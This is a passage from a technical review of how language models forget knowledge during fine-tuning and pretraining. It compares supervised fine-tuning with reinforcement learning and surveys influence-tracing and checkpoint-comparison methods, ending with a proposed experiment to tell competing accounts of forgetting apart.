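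Part of the reported advantage of reinforcement learning also came from the settings used for supervised training. *Retaining by Doing* had found the most forgetting when a Llama model with eight billion weights learned to answer general-knowledge questions. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* revisited this case with a different learning rate and batch size, and supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's score with essentially no loss of other abilities.

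In the same study, better settings did not always close the gap between supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers under the guidance of a copy that can see the correct solution. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

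*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports large losses from supervised training, with scores for general abilities falling by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model improved from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent on mathematics but stopped following instructions on how to format its answers.

### Whether the training text makes the difference

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the training text from that of the training method. They taught image-reading Qwen2.5 models to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles, which the models could not do at all before. They trained one copy with GRPO, then used its correct answers and the reasoning that led to them for supervised training of a fresh copy. Other copies learned from the answers alone or from reasoning that GPT-4o had written.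 They repeated the comparison with text-only models and mathematics problems.

The table gives the results for the models with seven billion weights, in per cent.

| Training | Jigsaw puzzles (new) | Locating objects in images (old) | Mathematics problems (new) | School mathematics (old) | Following instructions (old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 32.1 | 90.1 | 80.6 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 49.3 | 90.2 | 80.5 |
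| Supervised, answers only | 80 | 32.9 | 30.3 | 21.8 | 57.2 |
| Supervised, reasoning by GPT-4o | 78 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 85.8 | 64.4 |
| Supervised, reasoning by the GRPO model | 81 | 81.4 | 53.4 | 90.3 | 80.0 |

In the mathematics experiment, supervised training on text generated by the GRPO model removed nearly all the forgetting and gave the largest gain, so the text mattered more than the method. In the puzzle experiment, the same change greatly reduced forgetting but left the model nine points below its original score for locating objects, while GRPO lowered that score by less than one point. The GRPO run also used a tenth of the learning rate and a penalty on divergence from the original model, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that GRPO itself protects old abilities.

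Zhang and colleagues collected a model's reasoning at a point in GRPO training when it solved fewer than 5 per cent of the puzzles, and attached the correct answers. Supervised training on this text worked about as well as training on reasoning from the model that had mastered the puzzles. The text seems to help because it resembles the model's own writing.

To explain this, the researchers used Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, in which the matrix $K$ determines how an error on one text changes the predictions on another. They estimated a lower bound on the size of $K$ between the new training text and old answers. This bound was much larger for the bare answers than for either kind of reasoning, which fits the severe forgetting the bare answers caused. But in the puzzle model with three billion weights, $K$ was generally smaller for GPT-4o's reasoning than for the GRPO model's, even though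 GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting. The size of $K$ doesn't include the direction of the change, so it can't show whether the new text improves or worsens the old answers.

The original model assigned a higher probability to the GRPO model's reasoning than to GPT-4o's. Zhang and colleagues infer that learning the old material had made such reasoning more probable, and that by symmetry, training on the reasoning should do little harm to the old material. But some other part of pretraining could have made the reasoning probable, and the symmetry holds only for small plain gradient steps from the same weights. A simpler explanation is that the error term $G$ is smaller for tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, so familiar text tends to produce weaker updates. This also fits the role of low-probability tokens in Lin and colleagues' bound.

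### Facts and benchmark averages

The benchmarks in these studies measure knowledge and the ability to produce an acceptable answer together. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, most of the losses were on tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a response to a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including one of general knowledge, stayed comparatively stable. After Zhang and colleagues trained a model on bare puzzle answers, it often responded to a request to locate an object with a plain list of numbers instead of the required labelled format, though it may still have been able to locate the object. Much of the forgetting that a better learning rate or more familiar text prevents could therefore be loss of access to knowledge that remains in the model.

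A stable average does not show that the model kept each fact. A model that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly before and after fine-tuning may have lost a tenth of its original correct answers and gained as many new ones. The loss on web text, which Springer and colleagues used for their small models, can also stay stable when facts are lost, because names and dates make up only a small share of the tokens.

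There is less evidence about how the training recipe affects specific contents. Luo and colleagues showed that the learning rate changes how long a model retains deleted grammar rules, and Wang and colleagues showed that the optimiser changes how well a model learns rare biographies. None of the comparisons between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning tracked individual facts. An injection experiment could teach a model invented facts, then fine-tune copies of it to the same score on a new task with different learning rates, optimisers and sources of text. Measuring the log probability of each fact afterwards would show whether the settings that protect benchmark scores also protect the invented facts.

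## Methods for observing learning and forgetting during training

Tracking the log probability of each invented fact shows when a model forgets it. Explaining why also requires knowing which texts changed the weights, which weights changed, and how those changes affected the model. Several methods can recover part of this information, but researchers designed most of them to explain what a model has learned, so the methods need some adapting before they can explain forgetting.

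### Tracing a prediction to training texts

The most direct way to measure a text's effect is to train a copy of the model on it and compare the losses before and after, as Matelsky and colleagues did. This needs only the model's outputs, so it works even when researchers can't inspect the weights. But it takes a separate training run for every text.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, gets its estimates from a single run. If a model trains on one text per step, any change in the loss on a text $x$ during that step is due to that text. Adding up the changes over all the steps that used a text $z$ gives the influence of $z$ on $x$, and the influences of all the texts add up to the total fall in the loss on $x$. Texts with a positive influence are "proponents" of $x$, and texts with a negative influence are "opponents". In a batch, many texts share one step, so TracIn divides the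 change among them with the dot-product rule:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,x)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\alpha_t}{b}\;g_z(\theta_t)\cdot g_x(\theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $b$ is the number of texts in it, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The formula needs the weights at every step, which developers rarely keep. The practical version uses $K$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ instead:

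$$\text{TracInCP}(z,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\;g_z(\theta_i)\cdot g_x(\theta_i)$$

Garima and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. In another test, they gave a tenth of the training photographs wrong labels and ranked all the photographs by their influence on their own loss, expecting the mislabelled ones to come first. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled photographs, compared with less than half for two other methods. Estimates from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than estimates from the last checkpoint, because gradients had become small by the end.

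*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimates less accurate. A bigger problem for research on forgetting is that the checkpoint version scores $z$ as if the model had trained on it at every checkpoint. A text seen at step 1,000 gets the same score as an identical copy seen at step 100,000, although the early copy's effect had 99,000 more steps to fade. If the dot product is 3 at an early checkpoint and −3 at a late one, the two cancel at equal learning rates, even though the real influence would be positive if the model saw the text early and negative if it saw the text late. A study of forgetting therefore needs the step-by-step sum, or at least the checkpoint closest to when the model saw each text.

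### Influence functions and the inverse curvature

An influence function estimates how the final model would differ if one training text had counted slightly more. It assumes that training ended at a minimum of the total loss, where the gradients of all the texts cancel out. Extra weight on $z$ upsets this balance, and the model's weights move until the other texts' gradients restore it. For each unit of extra weight, the loss on $x$ changes by

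$$\text{IF}(z,x)=-\,g_x^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A negative value means that $z$ helps the model predict $x$, the opposite of TracIn's sign convention.

The inverse curvature accounts for the effect of training on the other texts. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and both texts have the gradient (1, 1). Each weight contributes 1 to the plain dot product, but their contributions to the influence function are 0.01 and 1, so 99 per cent of the influence comes from the low-curvature weight. Training on other texts would soon move the high-curvature weight back. The dot product thus estimates the immediate effect of a step, while the influence function estimates what would remain after training on the rest of the data.

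The influence function's assumptions fit language models poorly, which limits its use as a measure of retention. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop well before one. Many directions in a large network are completely flat, so $H$ has no inverse, and for a billion weights it would have $10^{18}$ entries. In practice, researchers add a small constant to the curvature and approximate $H$ one layer at a time, most often with EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to find flat directions. The formula also ignores the order of the data. *Position* points out that studies often confuse the effect a text would have if researchers reshuffled the data and retrained with its effect on one particular model. Forgetting depends on the order of the texts in a particular run, so an average over possible orders does not measure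 it.

Garima and colleagues also object that if the training data contain many copies of a text, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the text from the copies together.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the curvature by sampling. They start from a checkpoint and let the weights wander nearby, using noisy gradient steps and a pull back toward the starting point. At each sampled setting of the weights, they record the loss on every text of interest. The influence is then

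$$\text{BIF}(z,x)=-\,\text{Cov}(\ell_z,\ell_x)$$

where Cov is the covariance of the two losses across the samples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, giving $z$ more weight lowers the loss on $x$. Near an ordinary minimum, the weights wander furthest where the curvature is lowest, so the covariance approximately reproduces the classical formula. Unlike that formula, it is also defined in the middle of training.

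Each sample requires running the model on all the texts, but the method gives results for individual tokens without extra computation. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, it linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". In a speed test with 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models. EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which is worthwhile when researchers have many predictions to explain.

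To check accuracy, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier on random subsets of its data and compared its losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse on a Pythia model with 14 million weights, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. They did not repeat the retraining test on the large models because it would take too much compute, so the method's accuracy is untested on the models where its speed would be most useful.

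Lee and colleagues used the Bayesian method to follow influence over time in a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered it later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. They then left out individual examples for short periods of training, and the loss changed most when they left out an example at the time of its estimated peak influence. This test provides stronger evidence than a correlation. Researchers could run a similar one on a language model by restarting training from a checkpoint and withholding chosen texts for a few hundred steps.

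### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

TrackStar is a gradient method designed for the scale of pretraining. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied it to a model with eight billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. It scores a passage $z$ against a question and answer $x$ by

$$\frac{G(z)\cdot G(x)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(x)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{g_z}{\sqrt V}$$

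The calculation first divides each gradient entry by its typical size $\sqrt V$, as Adam does. The random matrix $P$ then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. The matrix $R$, which approximates the curvature, reduces components that many gradients share. The researchers estimated $R$ partly from the test questions to give their common wording less weight. Dividing by the vectors' lengths prevents long passages from ranking high just because their gradients are large.

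As a check, the researchers took the final model, trained it for one more step on a retrieved passage, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's ten best passages raised that probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search. Without either the division by length or the matrix $R$, the gain was 0.04 points. Restoring only the division by length raised the gain to 1.95 points.

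BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but those passages were not always the most influential. In a smaller test on Wikipedia, sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90 points. Many influential passages mention only part of the fact, such as a first name that suggests a nationality.

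The check shows which passages would teach the final model the most, which may not be the passages it learned the fact from. Once a model has learned a fact well, its gradient on that fact is small, and the ranking can become erratic. For example, the model correctly answered that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, but TrackStar's top passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and films. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suspect that this saturation especially affects very common facts, because the model learns them early. Repeating the search at earlier checkpoints would help, but it would require computing a separate set of gradients for each one.

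### Tracing changes to weights and directions

Loss change allocation divides a change in loss among the weights instead of the texts. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, define the share of weight $i$ at step $t$ as

$$A_{t,i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}(\theta_t)\;\big(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i}\big)$$

The shares add up to approximately the total change in the loss $L$ on the training data. A weight helps if its share is negative and hurts if its share is positive. To reduce the error from curvature, the researchers average the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step in the proportions 1:4:1. If the result is still off by more than 0.001, they divide the step into smaller parts.

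In their image classifiers, only 50 to 58 per cent of the weights lowered the loss in a typical step. Most weights alternated between lowering and raising it, and in one network they reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. In that network, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole. If language models behave similarly, researchers can learn little from a single step about which weights are losing a memory, and would have to add up each weight's share of the change in loss over many steps.

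Lan and colleagues needed the gradient on the entire training set at every step, which is practical only for small networks. Replacing $L$ with the loss on one text takes much less computation and shows which weights account for the model forgetting that text. The exact AdamW decomposition of Eichin and colleagues does this and also divides the change among the texts in the batch.

Single weights may be the wrong unit if a skill depends on many weights moving together. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divide the change in loss among directions. For a direction $b$ of length 1 and a movement $\Delta\theta$ of the weights, the share is

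$$(b\cdot g_x)(b\cdot\Delta\theta)+\tfrac12\,h_b(x)\,(b\cdot\Delta\theta)^2$$

where $h_b(x)$ is an estimate of the curvature of the loss on $x$ in that direction. They choose the most sharply curved directions at successive checkpoints, making each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones. They then group tokens whose losses fall at the same time along the same direction.

One test used a model with nine million weights that was learning to add three-digit numbers. The method had to find the tokens that require carrying a digit without using any information about carrying. In its best group, 97 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 79 per cent in the best group based on individual weights and 51 per cent in the best group based on ordinary loss curves.

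The method also showed what looks like interference in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Along one direction, the loss on appositions (such as "the capital" in "Paris, the capital of France") and the loss on similar noun phrases in lists changed in opposite ways, one rising as the other fell. The decreases were generally larger than the increases, so averaging over all tokens would have hidden the conflict.

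Kangaslahti and colleagues were studying learning, so for each direction they discarded the tokens whose loss rose overall. On average, these made up 47 per cent of the tokens in the addition task and 53 per cent in Wikipedia. A study of forgetting would start with the discarded tokens. The method would be difficult to scale up because the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps and had to calculate curvature repeatedly.

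### Reading what an update writes

The methods so far show that an update helped or harmed a text, but not what it wrote into the model. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, translate gradients into words. Their starting point is the outer-product rule. For a text with $n$ tokens, the gradient of a linear layer is a sum of $n$ outer products,

$$\sum_{p=1}^{n}\delta_p k_p^\top$$

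where $k_p$ is the layer's input at position $p$ and $\delta_p$ is the output error there. The whole matrix therefore contains no more than these $n$ pairs of vectors. Many of the vectors have the same length as the model's hidden states, so the matrix $U$ that normally turns a hidden state into logits can also turn them into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

This is easiest to see at the last layer, where the error is $U^\top G$ and $G$ is the prediction error from Ren and Sutherland's decomposition. The update moves the hidden state in the opposite direction to this error, so after training on the sentence about the colour of joy, translating the update into words should show it promoting "vermilion" and suppressing "brown". Translating $k_p$ in the same way could show which contexts the new word is tied to, and so where else the model might produce it. In earlier layers, hidden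 states may not correspond closely to words, so the translation is likely to be less reliable.

Storing the pairs of vectors can also take less space than storing the full gradient. For a layer of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, the full gradient has 4.2 million entries, while the vectors for a 64-token text contain 262,144 numbers, a sixteenth as many. The saving disappears at 1,024 tokens, so it helps with short facts but not long documents. The method also describes only the change from one update, and measurements at later steps are needed to find out how long that change lasts.

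### Features across checkpoints

A crosscoder compares a model's internal states at several checkpoints. It approximates the hidden state $h_c$ at each checkpoint $c$ as a sum of features:

$$h_c\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_{j,c}$$

The number $f_j$ measures how active feature $j$ is on a given token and is the same for all checkpoints. The vector $d_{j,c}$ describes how checkpoint $c$ represents the feature. Training the crosscoder keeps most activities at zero, so that each feature responds to something specific. If $d_{j,c}$ is nearly zero at a late checkpoint, the model no longer represents that feature in this form.

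*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the method to pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints. In a comparison of checkpoints trained on about 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, one feature responded to the word ending "ans", as in "vans". The earliest checkpoint accounted for 53 per cent of the feature's total effect, the middle one for 33 per cent and the latest for 15 per cent. The model may have replaced a crude detector of word endings with a better one, so a fading feature is not necessarily evidence of forgetting.

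Replacing the real hidden states with the crosscoder's approximations usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, or by about 0.35 for checkpoints far apart in training. An increase of 0.2 lowers the typical probability of a correct token by 18 per cent. This error is tolerable for studying grammar, but what the crosscoder fails to reproduce could easily include an individual rare fact. *Position* adds that sparse autoencoders, the single-model version of this method, can find different features when trained from different random starting points. They can even find plausible features in untrained models. A researcher who sees a feature vanish should therefore check that it also vanishes in a second crosscoder, and that removing it from the earlier checkpoint changes that checkpoint's answers.

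### Comparing texts seen earlier and later

A falling loss can hide forgetting, because a model that improves in general also improves on texts whose details it is losing. Lesci and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, deal with this by using texts that the model has not reached yet as a comparison group. The method, which comes from economics, is called difference-in-differences. If $s$ is a checkpoint just before the model sees a batch and $c$ is a later one, the estimated effect of the batch is

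$$\big[\ell_{\text{seen}}(s)-\ell_{\text{seen}}(c)\big]-\big[\ell_{\text{unseen}}(s)-\ell_{\text{unseen}}(c)\big]$$

where each $\ell$ is an average loss over a group of texts.

For example, suppose the loss starts at 2.50 for both groups:

| Checkpoint | Loss on the batch | Loss on unseen texts | Estimated effect of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the batch | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Soon after | 2.38 | 2.48 | 0.10 |
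| Much later | 2.30 | 2.36 | 0.06 |

The loss on the batch never rises, yet the model has lost 40 per cent of what the batch taught it.

The method needs only the losses at saved checkpoints, not gradients. It assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had seen neither, which is reasonable when the data is in random order. But it gives averages for whole batches rather than results for individual texts, and the estimate would be biased if copies of a supposedly unseen text appeared elsewhere in the data.

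The first Pythia test for an effect of data order found none. *Position* reports that later studies with better methods, including one by Lesci and colleagues, did find that models memorise texts seen later in training better.

### The cost of recording everything

The most complete record would contain each text's gradient from when the model trained on it. For a model with one billion weights and 2 bytes per number, one gradient takes 2 gigabytes. The gradients for a batch of 1,024 texts take about 2 terabytes, and those for all 143,000 steps of a Pythia run would take about 290 petabytes.

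A random projection like TrackStar's makes this manageable. Compressing each gradient to 32,768 numbers would take 64 kilobytes per text and roughly 10 terabytes for the whole run. TrackStar's own index held twice as many numbers per text for 365 million texts and took up 87 terabytes, consistent with 4 bytes per number.

A projection preserves dot products only approximately. In a projection to 32,768 numbers, the typical error in a cosine is about 0.0055 (1/√32,768). An alignment of 0.3 between two texts remains clear, but one of −0.0001 is too small to distinguish from the error. According to the overwriting account, many such small negative alignments could cause most forgetting.

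The total effect of many texts can be measurable even when their individual effects are too small to measure. Suppose the gradients of 100,000 texts each have a cosine of −0.0001 with a memory's gradient, and every gradient has length 1. The dot products add up to −10. If the texts' gradients are otherwise nearly perpendicular to each other, the projection error in that sum is only about 1.7. The record would then show that the texts together weaken the memory, but not which of them weaken it most. If the texts' gradients also share a large common component, the error in that component accumulates and could be larger than the total.

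A single projection of all the weights does not show which layers changed, so researchers would need a separate projection for each layer. They would have to apply AdamW's rescaling before compressing the gradients, because they cannot rescale each weight's gradient afterwards. Larger models may need larger projections. As projection size increased, TrackStar's scores had begun to level off at 65,536 numbers for models with 154 million and one billion weights, but were still improving for the model with eight billion.

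Researchers need far less storage if they choose the texts to follow before training starts. The training program can then compute the dot product of each text's gradient with each update and discard the gradients. For 1,000 texts and 143,000 steps, the results would take less than a gigabyte. However, researchers cannot later examine a text they did not choose in advance.

### What open training runs provide

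Researchers outside the large AI companies depend on developers who publish more than the final weights. Both Pythia and the first OLMo release include the order of the training data, but only the OLMo release includes the optimiser state (AdamW's running averages). Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, with more at the start.

Researchers could estimate Pythia's missing averages by computing gradients for the 100 batches before a checkpoint, using the checkpoint's weights. At typical settings, older batches contribute less than 1 per cent to either average. For the 33 Pythia checkpoints that Eichin and colleagues studied, this would take roughly 2 per cent of the original training computation. The result would be approximate because the weights changed during those 100 steps, but it would include the momentum that their simulation left out.

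Widely spaced checkpoints are enough for studying broad skills. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia, two generations of OLMo, and the open models Amber and Crystal on 91 simple tasks, about every 20 billion tokens. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81. Liu and colleagues could also use the similarity between tasks in a model's internal states to predict much of the learning curve for a combined task they had left out.

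Tracking single facts requires much more frequent records. At Pythia's batch size, checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart are 10,000 steps apart. In the injection experiment of Chang, Park and colleagues, the larger model had lost about two thirds of its gain on repeated text after only 1,000 steps. Developers don't have to save every step, because if they save the optimiser state and data order, researchers can replay the steps between two checkpoints and record them in full.

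### The case for studying training as it happens

*Position*, which Stella Biderman and five colleagues published in 2026, argues that the field relies too much on fixing finished models. The paper proposes three increasingly difficult tests of whether researchers understand training: predicting a property of the model before training ends, correcting training when it goes wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the desired property. For example, if a model had begun to memorise private data, developers could change the remaining training data before the memory became firmly fixed.

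So far, researchers can routinely predict only average loss. According to the paper, no one has yet solved how to predict which sequences a large model will memorise, given the data in a fixed order, without training the full model.

The basic reason to observe training when studying forgetting is that a fact a model learned and then lost can look the same in the finished model as a fact it never learned. The evidence that distinguishes them may exist only during training. Some object to studying the training process because developers can already improve models by trial and error, and because harmful behaviour needs fixing now. *Position* accepts that short-term fixes are often necessary but argues that they tend to be brittle.

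### An experiment to separate the accounts

One experiment could test the three accounts of forgetting against each other by combining inserted facts, recorded gradients and relearning tests. It would use two models trained on the same text, one with 20 million weights and one with a billion, both with their optimiser state saved. During 1,000 steps of ordinary training, the researchers would insert 1,000 invented facts, each ten times in varied wording. They would also insert control facts of the kind Zhou used, whose names and answers never appear together.

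Copies of each model would then train for 10,000 steps on one of two sets of 40 million biographies of other invented people. One set would describe 400,000 people 100 times each, and the other 4,000 people 10,000 times each. At about 48 bits per person, the facts about the 400,000 people amount to 19 million bits, and those about the 4,000 people to 0.2 million. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of one bit per parameter after 100 exposures, the facts about the larger group would take up nearly all of the small model's capacity but only 2 per cent of the large one's.

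Before this second stage, the researchers would compute the updates for a sample of the biographies and measure their alignment with each old fact. During the stage, they would record each old fact's log probability and its alignment with the actual AdamW update in each layer. With 20 tokens per fact and 240,000 tokens of biographies per batch, this would add about 8 per cent to the computation. Saving every biography's projected gradient at every tenth step would take about 260 gigabytes of storage.

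After 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the researchers would copy the models and retrain the copies on half of the old facts. They would compare how quickly the copies relearned these facts with how quickly they learned the control facts, and check whether the copies could also recall the other half of the old facts without being retrained on them.

| Measurement | Overwriting | Shortage of capacity | Lost access |
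|---|---|---|---|
| Which old facts fade first | Those that the sampled updates opposed most | No particular order, since all were equally frequent | Most of them together, regardless of individual alignment |
| Where forgetting is worst | Wherever the updates oppose the old facts, even in a model with ample room | In the small model trained on 400,000 people | Soon after the change of text, even in a model with ample room |
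| Old facts left out of retraining | Remain lost | Remain lost | Return |
| Relearning compared with control facts | The advantage shrinks as the fact's log probability falls | Facts relearned in the full model displace others | A large advantage remains even when recall is near zero |

The two sets of biographies may produce updates of different sizes, so the researchers would also have to compare forgetting after the weights have moved the same distance. To detect the random drift that Luo and colleagues described, they could repeat one run at a third of the learning rate. Damage from random drift should then take about nine times as long to appear, while damage from updates that consistently oppose earlier learning should take only three times as long.

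Some results would support a combination of accounts. If alignment predicts which facts each model loses, but the updates conflict much more when the small model trains on 400,000 people, a shortage of capacity probably causes the conflict, as Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues propose. If retraining recovers most facts at step 100 but not at step 10,000, the model first lost access to them and later lost the facts themselves.
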